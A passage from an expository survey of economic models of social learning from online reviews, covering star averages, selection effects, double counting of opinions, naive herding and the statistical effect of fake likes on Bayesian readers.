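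She won't do this indefinitely. As the belief falls towards 0, the loss on each sale grows towards 0.3, while the profit she can hope to recover later shrinks to nothing. At some point she does better to set a price that nobody will pay, and the reviews end, even though the hotel may be good. With quality levels of 0 and 1, Ifrach and colleagues prove this when

θ̄ + β < c

where β is the weight that the seller gives to profit from the next visitor relative to profit from the current one. With the numbers above, β would have to be below 0.3, which describes a very impatient seller. But the argument about shrinking gains works for any β below 1. A more patient seller simply holds out longer.

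A fixed price above cost would end learning sooner. At a price of 0.6, the keenest customers stop booking when the belief falls below 0.4, but a seller with an adjustable price can keep some of them until the belief falls below 0.3. For a hotel with empty rooms, one more guest costs little, so the problem is probably more serious for products that are expensive to make.

### Seeing outcomes but not choices

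A review on a hotel's page shows both what the guest chose and how it turned out. Often people see only the outcome, as when a traveller hears that her friends had a good holiday but not where they stayed. Wolitzky (2018) studies this situation in *Learning from Others' Outcomes*. He thinks it fits farming, where neighbours can see a harvest but not how the farmer produced it, better than restaurants, where passers-by can see full tables but not whether the diners enjoy their meals.

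In his example, a crop fails 10 percent of the time if a farmer uses one teaspoon of fertiliser per plant. Half a teaspoon is cheaper, but the crop then fails either 20 or 30 percent of the time, depending on the soil, and the saving is worthwhile only if the failure rate is 20 percent. New farmers see the harvests of a random sample of earlier farmers and choose half a teaspoon unless that evidence suggests the saving is not worthwhile.

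If everyone knew the truth, crops would fail 20 percent of the time where the half teaspoon was worthwhile and 10 percent where it was not, so a failure would be evidence that it was worthwhile. At the start, however, everyone uses the half teaspoon, and crops fail 20 percent of the time where it is worthwhile and 30 percent where it is not, so a failure is evidence against it. To reach the point where everyone knows the truth, the community would first have to pass through one where failures were equally common in both cases. Harvests would then provide no information, and new farmers would go back to the half teaspoon, so the community never learns the truth.

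However many harvests each farmer sees, the share who use the half teaspoon where it is worthwhile is never more than twice the share who use it where it is not. If each farmer sees a great many harvests, it ends up close to that limit. At best, everyone uses the half teaspoon where it is worthwhile, and half still use it where it is not. Farmers then avoid only half of the expected loss they would suffer if they always used it. The problem is specific to innovations that save money but give worse results. If an innovation may improve results, Wolitzky finds that people adopt it correctly once they see enough outcomes. Farmers can overcome the problem if the half teaspoon suits some soil types better than others and they see their neighbours' soil types as well as their harvests.

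In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) return to a model in which people choose one after another, each with a private signal and a record of every earlier outcome in order. Their first example can describe a hotel with rooms on the street and rooms on a courtyard. One side is quieter, but nobody knows which. Guests sleep well three times out of four on the quieter side and once in four on the other. Reviews report how each guest slept but not which side she chose.

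Suppose the public belief is evenly balanced, so guests follow their own signals, and 60 percent of them choose correctly. Then 55 percent sleep well whichever side is quieter, so guests learn nothing from the reviews about which side that is, and the belief stays balanced. Danenberg and Wolitzky call this "match confounding". If private beliefs range more widely than from about 0.3 to 0.7, the public belief can converge to this point from a range of starting beliefs. Guests then choose correctly only 60 to 75 percent of the time, however many reviews accumulate. If the range is narrower, guests learn which side is quieter from almost any starting belief.

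Weak private signals help because guests with little evidence of their own follow the public belief, so readers know which side each guest chose and can attribute her night to that side. This reverses Smith and Sørensen's result, in which strong private signals correct a mistaken crowd because others see someone go against it. In this model, readers can't see such choices, which only make the outcomes harder to interpret.

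Confounding can also occur when people's response to a problem makes it harder to detect. Danenberg and Wolitzky imagine parents who see how many children fall ill but not who was vaccinated. If the disease is highly infectious, 90 percent of unvaccinated children and 20 percent of vaccinated children fall ill. If it is less infectious, the rates are 80 and 10 percent. If 57 percent of parents vaccinate when the disease is highly infectious and 43 percent when it is less so, about half of all children fall ill either way, and parents cannot tell from the illness rate how infectious the disease is. This can happen only if parents' private information is good enough to produce that difference in vaccination rates.

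More detailed outcomes make confounding much less likely. With more than two possible outcomes, learning stops only if each outcome is as common in one case as in the other, and Danenberg and Wolitzky show that this would take a coincidence. But the extra detail has to carry information of its own, so a star scale does not help if the number of stars depends only on whether the guest slept well. There is also no confounding if reviewers name what they bought, so the risk is greatest where a single rating covers very different rooms or services.

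Private signals help learning in Wolitzky's model of farmers but hinder it in Danenberg and Wolitzky's model of guests. The farmers see an undated random sample and cannot tell what each neighbour knew when he chose. Without good private signals, their beliefs start too far from the truth to move past the uninformative point. The guests see every outcome in order, so without private signals they could work out every earlier choice exactly. The guests' model is closer to a site that lists all its reviews by date, and the farmers' model is closer to a traveller who asks a few acquaintances.

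## Learning from star averages and other summaries

Most sites first show an average, a percentage of likes or a bar chart of stars rather than a dated list of reviews, and many travellers look no further. These summaries hide the order of the reviews, so travellers cannot work out what each guest believed when she booked.

How much a review reveals about a hotel depends on the hotel's reputation when the guest booked. In the like-or-dislike example, with tastes spread between −1 and 1, a dislike multiplies the odds that the hotel is good by 0.60 if its reputation was bad when the guest booked, and by 0.67 if its reputation was good. A reader who sees only the totals, such as "62 likes, 38 dislikes", can't tell which figure to use for each dislike, as she could with the full history. To calculate the exact probability that the hotel is good, she would have to go through all of the more than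 10²⁷ orders in which those reviews could have arrived and, for each order, work out what each guest would have believed. Besbes and Scarsini (2018), in *On Information Distortions in Online Ratings*, call this calculation intractable for the similar case of an average score.

### Positive and negative selection

Someone reading a hotel's displayed rating needs to know how the hotel's reputation affects it when quality stays the same. Acemoglu and colleagues call selection negative if a better reputation lowers the reported share of favourable reviews, and positive if it raises that share. The same hotel can show either, depending on the denominator the site uses.

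| Hotel | Likes as a share of reviews | Likes as a share of all visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, bad name | 58% | 29% |
| Poor, good name | 50% | 50% |
| Good, bad name | 75% | 38% |
| Good, good name | 67% | 67% |

The middle column shows negative selection, because a good reputation attracts guests who are less keen. The right-hand column includes visitors who looked and left, and it shows positive selection. A good reputation persuades more people to book, and their bookings add more likes than the lower rate of liking takes away. Few sites could show the right-hand figure without publishing how many people viewed the page and left.

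### When a summary reveals quality

When visitors see only a summary, they no longer share one public belief that everyone can reconstruct, so the martingale proof does not carry over. Acemoglu and colleagues instead use a condition called separation. It compares the range of shares that one review option, or a group of options, could have at a poor hotel with the range it could have at a good hotel, as each hotel's reputation varies from terrible to excellent. Strict separation holds if the two ranges do not touch, and weak separation allows them to meet at a point.

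Strict separation holds in the middle column because, whatever earlier guests believed, a poor hotel's long-run share of likes lies between 50 and 58 percent and a good hotel's between 67 and 75 percent. After a thousand reviews, chance moves the share by only about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so readers can tell the two apart.

They prove that strict separation is enough for readers to learn the truth, provided that the keenest customer would still buy a product she knew to be poor. They also prove a partial converse, that if the page reports two options and selection is negative, readers learn the truth if and only if weak separation holds. The condition holds for many common distributions of taste, including uniform and normal ones, if the page reports the share of every option. It can fail when many customers with similar doubts start to buy at the same moment.

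Acemoglu and colleagues construct such a case. Half of travellers are enthusiasts with a taste of about 1/2, who always book. The other half are doubters with a taste of about −7/8, who book only when the public belief is at least 7/8. Surprises are close to −7/4, −1/4, 1/4 or 7/4, each equally likely. Three quarters of enthusiasts leave a like whether the hotel is good or poor. Doubters leave a like half the time at a good hotel and a quarter of the time at a poor one.

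A good hotel with a good reputation therefore has 5/8 likes among its reviews, and a poor one with a bad reputation has 6/8. Suppose readers took a share of 5/8 to mean that the hotel is good. A poor hotel that began with a few dislikes would start with a share below 5/8, and readers would think it poor. Only enthusiasts would book, and their likes would push the share up to 5/8. Readers would then think the hotel good, so doubters would book too, and their dislikes would push the share back down. The poor hotel's share would stay near 5/8, where a good hotel's share also settles, so readers could not tell the two apart.

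The share of likes among all visitors reveals quality in this case, although separation fails here too. A good hotel with a bad reputation has about 3/8 likes, and a poor one with a good reputation has 4/8. But a better reputation now raises the share, which improves the reputation further, so the small difference between enthusiasts' reviews of good and poor hotels grows instead of cancelling out. That difference exists because tastes and surprises are close to, but not exactly, the values given above. Acemoglu and colleagues plot the outcomes after 1,000 visitors, and the distributions for good and poor hotels are distinct.

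### How fast readers learn

To compare displays that all succeed eventually, Acemoglu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told from data from another. If the true probabilities of the possible reviews are f₁, f₂ and so on, and the probabilities under the rival hypothesis are g₁, g₂ and so on, then

D(f ‖ g) = f₁ ln(f₁/g₁) + f₂ ln(f₂/g₂) + …

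D is the average amount that one review adds to the log odds in favour of the truth. After n reviews, the odds are roughly e^(nD).

Take a good hotel that readers have come to think good, so 2/3 of its reviews are likes. With the full history, the rival hypothesis is a poor hotel with the same good name, where half the reviews would be likes:

(2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) ≈ 0.057

With only the share of likes, their theorem takes the rival to be a poor hotel whose guests also knew that it was poor. It would get 7/12 likes, which is closer to 2/3 and so harder to rule out:

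(2/3) ln(8/7) + (1/3) ln(4/5) ≈ 0.015

Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 80 reviews at the first rate and about 310 at the second. For a poor hotel, the rates are 0.066 and 0.015 per review. Once people know the hotel is poor, however, only half of visitors book, so the rates per visitor are half as large.

These figures are long-run approximations. They leave out the effect of the first reviews, when beliefs are still unsettled, and they average over chance variation in reviews. For about two thirds of good hotels, the odds after 80 reviews with the full history would be between 5 to 1 and 1,900 to 1.

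The second rate is probably also too low. A poor hotel could reach 67 percent likes only through a lucky run, and for part of that run readers would have thought it good. They would have booked in larger numbers and left likes only half the time, which makes the run less likely than the formula assumes. The hotel would most likely reach 67 percent by keeping its share at about 63 percent, just under the level at which readers change their minds, for nearly two thirds of its reviews, and then getting about 74 percent likes in the rest. Allowing for this raises the rate to about 0.045, or roughly 100 reviews. Hiding the order still slows readers down, but by a quarter rather than by a factor of four.

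The same objection applies to a more surprising conclusion by Acemoglu and colleagues, that under positive selection readers learn faster from a summary than from the full history. In the right-hand column of the table, a reader with the full history has to tell 67 percent from 50, the figure for a poor hotel with a good name. If the alternative is a poor hotel with a bad name, she has to tell 67 percent from 29, which is much easier.

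But a poor hotel that reached 67 percent would have had a good reputation along the way, so 50 percent is the relevant figure for a reader of the summary as well. More generally, the latest total cannot contain more evidence than the series of totals. Anyone who had the series could work out what each earlier visitor believed, and so would learn at the full-history rate. In the long run, learning from a summary can be nearly as fast as learning from the full history, but not faster.

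### Finer scales

A finer scale speeds up learning as long as guests keep the same standards. Suppose the site adds a "love" button, and guests press it if their satisfaction is at least 2. At a good hotel with a good name, a third of guests now press each button. At a poor hotel with the same name, a sixth press "love", a third "like" and half "dislike". A "love" therefore doubles the odds that the hotel is good, while a "like" no longer changes them. A reader who sees the full history now needs 48 reviews, instead of 81, to reach odds of 99 to 1. With only two buttons, delighted and merely content guests both pressed "like", so readers couldn't separate the strong evidence from the uninformative reviews. Merging two options always loses information unless they have the same likelihood ratio.

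An average star score also merges options, since ten four-star ratings give the same average as five threes and five fives. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that readers learn no faster from an average than from the share of each rating. The loss can be small. If the three buttons counted as one, two and three points and all the guests had booked on a good reputation, readers of the average would need 49 reviews instead of 48. Differences between guests' stays matter much more. Doubling the spread of surprises, so that they range from −6 to 6, raises the reviews needed with two buttons from 81 to about 330.

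Adding rating options can slow learning if it changes how people rate. In another of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, surprises range from −2 to 2 and guests choose between two ratings, split at a satisfaction of 0. A reader with the full history then needs 35 reviews. If the site offers three ratings instead, guests give the top one for a satisfaction above 1/2 and the bottom one for anything below −1/2. The reader then needs 28 reviews if the page separates all three ratings, but 36 if it reports only whether each guest gave the top one.

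The wording of a rating scale can also change the standards people apply, sometimes for the better. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports a randomised trial on a large online labour market, where clients rate freelancers at the end of a job. Average ratings on such platforms are often so high that they barely separate good workers from bad ones. The trial gave clients a new question with answers skewed towards praise, such that satisfied clients still had to choose between degrees of approval. Ratings became less inflated and substantially more informative.

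### Taking the average at face value

All the readers so far correct for who booked. Besbes and Scarsini ask what happens if they don't, and simply take the average review as the hotel's quality. In their model quality can take many values, and guests report their satisfaction as a number. The average then settles at a value x that solves

x = Q + E[θ | θ ≥ m − x]

where Q is the true quality, θ is taste and m is the price. The last term is the average taste of the people who book when they believe that quality is x. It is never negative, because average taste in the whole population is zero and booking screens out the least keen. Readers therefore overestimate quality, unless the hotel is so good that everyone would book it anyway.

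With tastes spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a price of 0, the equation gives x = (1 + 2Q)/3 for qualities from 0 to 1.

| True quality | Average if readers take it at face value | Average if readers correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The error is largest for the worst hotels. Better hotels always have higher averages, so readers still rank hotels correctly, but the differences between them look smaller than they are. An inflated average also attracts guests who don't like the hotel much, and their reviews pull the average down, which limits the error.

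At the hotel of quality 0, one visitor in six still loses money by booking. The loss averages about 0.03 per visitor, compared with an average gain of 0.25 for informed visitors, and it does not shrink as reviews accumulate.

The correction is simple. A reader looks for the quality y that would produce the average she sees if everyone believed y:

average = y + E[θ | θ ≥ m − y]

In the example, this means doubling the average and subtracting 1. Besbes and Scarsini prove that if all readers do this, their estimates converge to the true quality, provided the distribution of tastes meets a mild condition, which uniform and normal distributions satisfy. The total loss over N visitors then grows no faster than √N, so the loss per visitor goes to zero. Readers do not need to know how many reviews there are. But like the reweighting of counts in Zhao's model, the rule requires knowledge that ordinary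 customers may not have, in this case how tastes are distributed.

Readers also have to know how other readers behave. Suppose half of readers take the average at face value and the other half assume that everyone corrects it. A hotel of quality 0.5 then looks like 0.42 to the second group, because less keen guests from the naive half book it and lower the average. Careful readers who know the share of naive ones can allow for this and still learn the hotel's true quality.

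Careful readers make naive ones worse off. When all readers are naive, they estimate the quality of the hotel of quality 0 at 0.33. When half are careful, the naive readers' estimate rises to about 0.4, because careful readers stay away unless the hotel suits them, so the reviews come from keener guests. The loss per naive visitor rises by more than a third.

### When raters differ

The correct ranking in Besbes and Scarsini's model depends on all hotels drawing guests from the same population and all guests reporting on the same scale. Film ratings do not meet these conditions. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, combined data from IMDb and MovieLens and measured users' experience by how many ratings they had posted. Experienced users chose better films, judging by Academy Awards and nominations, and gave lower ratings than novices to more than 98 percent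 of films, so better films tended to have stricter raters. Adjusting for this reversed the order of the two films in more than 8 percent of pairwise comparisons. The adjusted ratings also matched external measures of quality better than the raw ratings.

If customers want different things, there may be no common ranking for an average to reveal. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, tested this with online participants under 30 or over 50. Each chose between a safe payment and two pop-culture quizzes that paid according to performance. In one kind of market the same quiz was easier for both age groups, and in the other each group did better on a different quiz. Each kind of market had 14 separate sequences of 30 participants, who saw the average and number of star ratings left by those before them.

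Ratings raised earnings where both age groups found the same quiz easier. Where the groups differed, ratings left average earnings unchanged and shifted money towards whichever group the early ratings happened to favour. Showing each group its own ratings restored the gain. Because 97 percent of participants left a rating, missing ratings do not explain the failure. Participants in the experiment had little other information about the quizzes, so ratings probably matter less on a site with photographs and descriptions.

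The same score for the same product can also mean something different when the mix of reviewers changes. In October 2019 the video game store Steam began prompting players for a review, apparently after about three hours of play. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, used 21.6 million reviews of 315 games to compare those written just before and just after three hours of play. After Steam introduced the prompt, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above three hours as just below, and the gap between the two groups' shares of positive reviews grew by 6.6 percentage points.

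Above 50 percent, the higher a score is, the less a given shift in opinion moves it. If R is the share of positive reviews, a small change in the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative reviews changes R by R(1 − R) times as much. A shift in opinion that lowers a score of 50 percent by 5 points therefore lowers a score of 90 percent by only about 2. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether a label with fixed percentage boundaries, like Steam's, responded to downturns in the reviews that players wrote in their first two hours of play. Among reviews written just after three hours of play, the label responded to 42 percent of downturns before the prompt and 12 percent afterwards. Among those written just before three hours, the figure fell only from 47 to 41 percent.

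The reviews had lost little information, because their larger number made up for the weaker response of each. A reader who knew the new scale could still have spotted most of what she could before. Changing the label's boundaries would have involved a tradeoff, because none of the alternative rules the researchers tried caught more downturns than the existing label without also raising more false alarms.

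## Counting the same opinion twice, and other errors of inference

A diner enjoys a meal and rates the restaurant excellent. Her rating persuades a second diner to go, and he leaves a good rating too. When she returns to the site and sees his rating, she grows surer of her opinion and posts another good rating, not realizing that his opinion partly reflects her own. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles use this story to introduce double counting, which they call data incest, the error of treating opinions that share a source as independent.

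Suppose two diners start from even odds that a restaurant is good, each receives an independent signal that it is, with an accuracy of 0.7, and they post their beliefs as probabilities. The first posts 0.7. The second combines her report with his own signal and posts 0.845. If she now multiplies his odds by her own 7/3, she gets 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.927. But there are only two signals, and his 0.845 already includes both, so she should adopt his number unchanged.

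### Who has read whom

Correcting for double counting requires knowing who read whom. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles record this in an information graph. Each node is one opinion, posted by one person at one time, so the first diner has two nodes. An arrow runs from node m to node n if whoever posted n had already seen m. The graph's transitive closure adds an arrow from m to n wherever a chain of arrows leads from m to n, so the arrows into n identify everyone whose evidence has reached n, directly or through other people. The fair rating for n is the probability of high quality given all those opinions, with each person's evidence counted once.

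The calculation is easiest in log odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. Let R(j) be the contribution of person j's own evidence. If everyone before person n has a correct belief, the log odds of each earlier person m are the sum of R(j) over everyone whose evidence has reached m, including m. If the prior is not even, it has to stay out of these sums, or readers will count it repeatedly too. Person n then has to weight the earlier beliefs so that their weighted sum contains each relevant R(j) exactly once.

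Write the transitive closure as a table T, with T(j, m) = 1 if j's evidence has reached m or if j is m, and 0 otherwise. For every earlier person j, the weights w must satisfy

T(j, 1) × w(1) + T(j, 2) × w(2) + … + T(j, n − 1) × w(n − 1) = T(j, n)

In matrix form the solution is

w = T⁻¹ t

where T covers the nodes before n and t is the new node's column. The inverse always exists, because opinions travel only forward in time. The weights depend on who read whom and not on what anyone thought.

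### A correction with a negative weight

Take four people. Persons 2 and 3 both read person 1, and person 4 reads 2 and 3. The closure table for the first three and the column for the fourth are

| Evidence from | has reached 1 | has reached 2 | has reached 3 | has reached 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows give w(2) = 1 and w(3) = 1. The first row requires w(1) + w(2) + w(3) = 1, so w(1) = −1. Person 4 should therefore add the log odds of persons 2 and 3 and subtract those of person 1.

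If p is 0.7 and all three signals are good, person 1's log odds are 0.85, and persons 2 and 3 each have log odds of 1.69. A naive reader adds the log odds of persons 2 and 3 and gets 3.39, a probability of 0.967, but this counts person 1's signal twice. Subtracting 0.85 gives 2.54, a probability of 0.927, which is correct for three good signals.

Person 4 can make this subtraction only if she can also see person 1's belief. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles prove that, in general, their rule can produce the fair rating from the opinions person n has seen directly if and only if those include every opinion with a non-zero weight. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) has the same kind of condition, but there a network administrator makes the correction. If person 4 sees person 1's belief and doesn't correct for it, her error grows, because she now counts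 person 1's signal three times and her probability rises from 0.967 to 0.986.

Without person 1's belief, a reader who knows the network can sometimes work out what she needs. If person 2 reports 0.845, both signals must have been good. In other cases the reports don't contain enough information. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles describe a poll in which six voters have each heard the same influential person, whose signal favours candidate B. The six voters' own signals favour A, and all signals are 80 percent accurate. Each voter's two signals cancel out, so all six report an even chance. The pollster, whose own signal favours B, concludes that B is ahead with probability 0.8. If she also polls the influential person, she can recover the six hidden signals, and the probability that A is ahead rises to 0.996. If she can't, the six reports are equally consistent with the influential person's signal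 favouring A and all six voters' signals favouring B.

Unlike person 4, a website may be able to apply the weights to every earlier opinion, in which case they always give the fair rating. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles limit the calculation to opinions from the reader's own contacts because they think people are more likely to accept a rating that comes from their friends. They suggest having one administrator who knows the network and computes the weights, and another who sees the ratings but not the network. Getting a complete graph is harder, because a site can log which pages a customer opened before posting but not what her sister told her on the phone.

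The correction helps more in some networks than in others. In one simulation, a senior manager gives her view to two middle managers, who consult their staff and report back to her. If she treats their reports as independent, her estimate on a ten-level scale has an average squared error of 0.31. The correction reduces this to 0.14. In a denser network, it reduced the last person's error from 0.31 to 0.22.

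### Do people double count?

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles also analyse an experiment that psychologists at the University of British Columbia ran in 2013 with 36 undergraduates. In each of 1,658 trials, two students judged which of two grids of circles had the larger average diameter. The averages differed by only 4 to 8 percent. The students took turns answering, and before each answer they saw their own previous answer and their partner's. A trial ended when neither student had changed their answer for three rounds.

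The pairs reached agreement in 66 percent of trials. In 79 percent, the sequence of answers allowed double counting because one student's answer could have influenced the partner's next answer, which the first student then saw. In 21 percent, this pattern occurred and at least one student changed an answer.

The 79 percent measures how often students could have double counted. A high figure is unsurprising, since the design showed each student the partner's last answer. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles acknowledge that nobody recorded the students' private impressions, so they cannot be certain that double counting changed anyone's answer. A student might also have switched because she looked at the circles again, or because she sensibly gave weight to her partner's opinion.

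In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (2018), Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker gave each participant a private signal, a whole number that the experimenters also knew. Each participant saw earlier participants' entries and earned more the closer her own entry came to the sum of all the signals so far. Participants did not need probability theory, but they did need to understand which signals the earlier entries already included.

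When participants moved one at a time, the right strategy was to add their own number to the latest entry, and 75 percent did so. Most of the others erred towards double counting. Participants still earned 76 percent of the maximum, while they would have earned 71 percent by ignoring everyone else.

In the other treatment, four people moved at a time. Suppose the first four numbers are all 5 and the next four are all 0. The first four people enter 5 each, and the next four, if they reason correctly, enter 20 each. The true total is 20, but the last four entries add up to 80, and all eight add up to 100. The right method in the third round is to add the four latest entries and subtract three times the sum of the first four, which gives 80 − 60 = 20. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles's formula also assigns a weight of −3 to each first-round entry.

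Participants subtracted earlier entries in about 35 percent of third-round decisions and about 10 percent of later ones. Most games ended with entries at least ten times too far from zero, and on average people would have earned substantially more by ignoring one another. Eyster and colleagues suggest applying the same reasoning to customer reviews. If yesterday's reviewers were all delighted and today's reviewer read their reviews but is only pleased, her review is bad news. They acknowledge that adding numbers may differ from judging restaurants, and that people might do better or worse in real life.

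### Naive herding

*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) analyzes the long-run effects of everyone double counting. Its naive customers assume that each earlier choice reflects only that person's private signal, forgetting that she too was watching others. Eyster and Rabin attribute this error to limited attention, not to a conscious belief that everyone else ignores the crowd.

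When people make a yes-or-no choice and signals take two values, naive customers make the same choices as Bayesian ones but hold different beliefs. After a hundred diners in a row have gone to restaurant A, a Bayesian counts two independent signals for A, while a naive diner counts a hundred. A single unfavourable newspaper report therefore hardly moves the naive diner, and the cascade is no longer fragile. Eyster and Rabin cite laboratory evidence from Kübler and Weizsäcker that longer cascades are more stable.

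Naive customers can also go wrong in settings where Bayesians always learn the truth. Suppose each person posts her exact belief after seeing all the earlier posts. A Bayesian needs only the latest post, which already contains all the earlier evidence. A naive reader adds up all the posts, so she counts an early signal once for every route by which it could have reached her. There are 2^(t−2) such routes from person 1 to person t, since each person in between may or may not be on the route. The first signal therefore gets as much weight as all the later ones together.

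In the following example, the first visitor's signal alone gives a probability of 0.8 that the hotel is good, and each later visitor's signal alone gives a probability of 0.3.

| Visitor | Bayesian belief that the hotel is good | Naive belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

The fifth naive visitor is 99 percent sure that the hotel is good, even though four of the five signals were unfavourable. To conclude that the hotel is poor, the sixth visitor would need a signal with odds of about 13,000 to 1 against it. With the unbounded pair of signal distributions, only about one visitor in 6,500 to a poor hotel has such a signal, and the required strength grows with each visitor.

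Eyster and Rabin simulated this process with the same pair of distributions. The tenth person in a naive crowd gave the truth a probability of 5 percent or less in about 11 percent of runs, compared with 0.2 percent of runs for Bayesians. Some naive crowds stay wrong forever, even though arbitrarily strong signals exist and everyone posts her exact belief. Naive people can therefore do worse by observing others than by ignoring them. If the penalty is the fourth power of the distance between the posted belief and the truth, their long-run average loss is about 0.11, whereas someone who always posted 0.5 would lose 0.06.

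The theory also predicts that naive visitors' confidence grows quickly, because they multiply the earlier posts together. If a long line of them all post beliefs between 90 and 99 percent, the hotel is probably poor, because only a steady supply of bad private signals could have kept their beliefs below 99 percent.

Eyster and Rabin also prove that naive beliefs always end in certainty, whether right or wrong. Their proof had a gap because it showed that a particular sum is not zero at any finite point, but the sum could still approach zero. Sánchez Peña (2026) supplied the missing step in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* without changing the result.

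Naive readers count each earlier signal only once if they see only the previous person's belief, because each signal then reaches them by a single route. In the number-adding experiment, the correct rule outnumbered the fully naive one 14 to 1 from the third round on when people moved one at a time, but the naive rule was more common, by 3 to 2, when they moved four at a time. The fully naive customer is best treated as an extreme case.

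### Small mistakes about other people's tastes

Customers can also understand that others learn from one another but be slightly wrong about others' tastes. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, by Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), studies a large population in which each person gets one private signal at the start, then repeatedly meets others at random and sees what they choose. Choices depend on taste as well as on beliefs about quality. Everyone learns the true quality if they all know how tastes are distributed, but even an arbitrarily small error about that distribution can make everyone certain of one particular quality level, whatever the true quality is.

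For example, suppose quality lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and tastes are spread evenly between −2 and 2. A traveller books if her taste plus the quality she expects is at least 0. If everyone believes that quality is 0.8, then 70 percent book. Now suppose travellers slightly misjudge how tastes are spread, and expect 70.3 percent to book at a hotel of quality 0.8. When they see 70 percent, they lower their estimate to 0.79. Slightly fewer people then book, and travellers lower their estimate again. Suppose that at 0.2 they err the other way, expecting 54.7 percent and seeing 55, so their estimate gradually rises. If they make no error at 0.5, everyone ends up certain that quality is 0.5, even though no forecast of the booking share was ever off by more than half a percentage point.

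This happens because bookings depend on quality only through travellers' beliefs about it. The initial private signals become less important, and after that the population is reacting to its own beliefs. Frick and colleagues call such learning "decoupled" from the truth. The final estimate depends on which error people make. If one percentage point of bookings in the example were fake and nobody allowed for them, the estimate would rise by 0.04 in each round until it reached the maximum, even for the worst hotel.

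Fewer possible quality levels make the population less sensitive to error. If the hotel's possible levels in the example are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, travellers who believe the level is 0.8 and see 70 percent booking keep that belief, because 0.7 would fit much worse. If the levels are 0.01 apart, the estimate falls from 0.8 to about 0.63. Frick and colleagues prove that the tolerable error shrinks to zero as the scale becomes finer, and they argue that a consumer protection agency may do better to release only vague information.

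By contrast, Bohren and Hauser found that learning withstands small errors in the usual model where people choose one after another, whose assumptions rule out decoupling. Customer reviews should be closer to this case, since they keep adding new evidence about the hotel itself. Small errors are more dangerous when a site displays only popularity. But Zhao's result on misread display rules shows that some small errors persist however long the record grows.

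### Condescension

Arieli and co-authors use "condescending" for customers who underestimate the quality of others' private information. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* shows that mild condescension improves outcomes, but too much condescension, or overrating others' information, makes them worse.

Suppose again that F(x), the probability of a private belief of x or lower, behaves like x^α near zero, so a larger exponent means strong signals are rarer. Condescending visitors think everyone else's exponent is β, which is larger than α. If β exceeds α by less than 1, learning is efficient and the expected number of wrong choices is finite.

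A rough calculation shows where the two limits come from. In a run of bookings, each visitor who books adds evidence by not having had a strong contrary signal. If visitors think strong signals are rare, they learn little from their absence, and their confidence grows slowly. After n bookings, the chance they give to the crowd being wrong is proportional to n^(−1/β). A visitor goes against the crowd if her own signal outweighs that confidence. If the hotel is poor, this happens with a probability proportional to

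n^(−α/β)

Because β is larger than α, these probabilities add up to infinity as n grows, so somebody is certain to break the wrong run, and soon enough to keep its expected length finite. If the hotel is good, equally strong signals against it are much rarer, and the probability is proportional to

n^(−(α+1)/β)

These have a finite sum only if β is less than α + 1. Beyond that point, visitors trust the crowd so little that misleading private signals keep interrupting correct runs. If β is less than α, the first set of probabilities also has a finite sum, and a wrong run can last forever.

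With the unbounded pair, α is 1, so learning is inefficient for Bayesian visitors, but it would be efficient if they thought the exponent for others was 1.5. Brandl and colleagues note that condescending visitors behave as a planner would want. Each relies on her own signal more than is best for her, so later visitors learn more from her actions. Brandl and colleagues also cite earlier simulations by Bernardo and Welch in which a few overconfident people improved learning in a similar way.

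## Fake and paid reviews

Customers in the models so far may misread one another, but they all report honestly. On real sites, some sellers write their own praise, pay for it, or post complaints about a rival. A reader who can't identify these reviews has to treat the reviews on the page as a mix of honest and dishonest ones, which changes the probabilities used in Bayes' rule.

### Invented likes

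Suppose a good restaurant gets a like from 80 percent of its diners and a bad one from 40 percent. If a share f of the reviews on the page are invented likes, the probability that a review is a like becomes

good place: f + (1 − f) × 0.8

bad place: f + (1 − f) × 0.4

When f is 30 percent, the probability that a review is a like is 0.86 at a good place and 0.58 at a bad one. A like therefore multiplies the odds that a place is good by 0.86/0.58, or 1.48, instead of the 2 it would on an honest page. A dislike still cuts the odds to a third, because all the fakes in this example are likes and they reduce the share of dislikes by the same proportion at both places. The learning rate at a good place, by the Kullback–Leibler measure used earlier for star averages, falls from about 0.33 to 0.18 per review.

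| Invented likes | Likes at a good place | Likes at a bad place | Reviews needed to recognise a good place, if the reader knows the share | What a reader who ignores fakes concludes about a bad place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 40% | 14 | bad, after about 12 reviews |
| 10% | 82% | 46% | 17 | bad, after about 17 |
| 30% | 86% | 58% | 25 | bad, after about 77 |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 40 | good, after about 30 |

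The last two columns give the typical number of reviews needed to reach odds of 99 to 1. A reader who knows the share of fake reviews always learns the truth eventually. A reader who ignores fakes adds ln 2 (0.69) to her log odds for each like and subtracts ln 3 (1.10) for each dislike, so she comes to believe that a place is good if more than 61 percent of its reviews are likes. A bad place passes that level once fake likes make up more than about 36 percent of its reviews.

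Too much suspicion also misleads readers. If a reader assumes that 30 percent of the reviews are fake when none are, she needs about 48 reviews to recognise a good place instead of 14. If she assumes that more than about 46 percent are fake, she eventually decides that the good place is bad.

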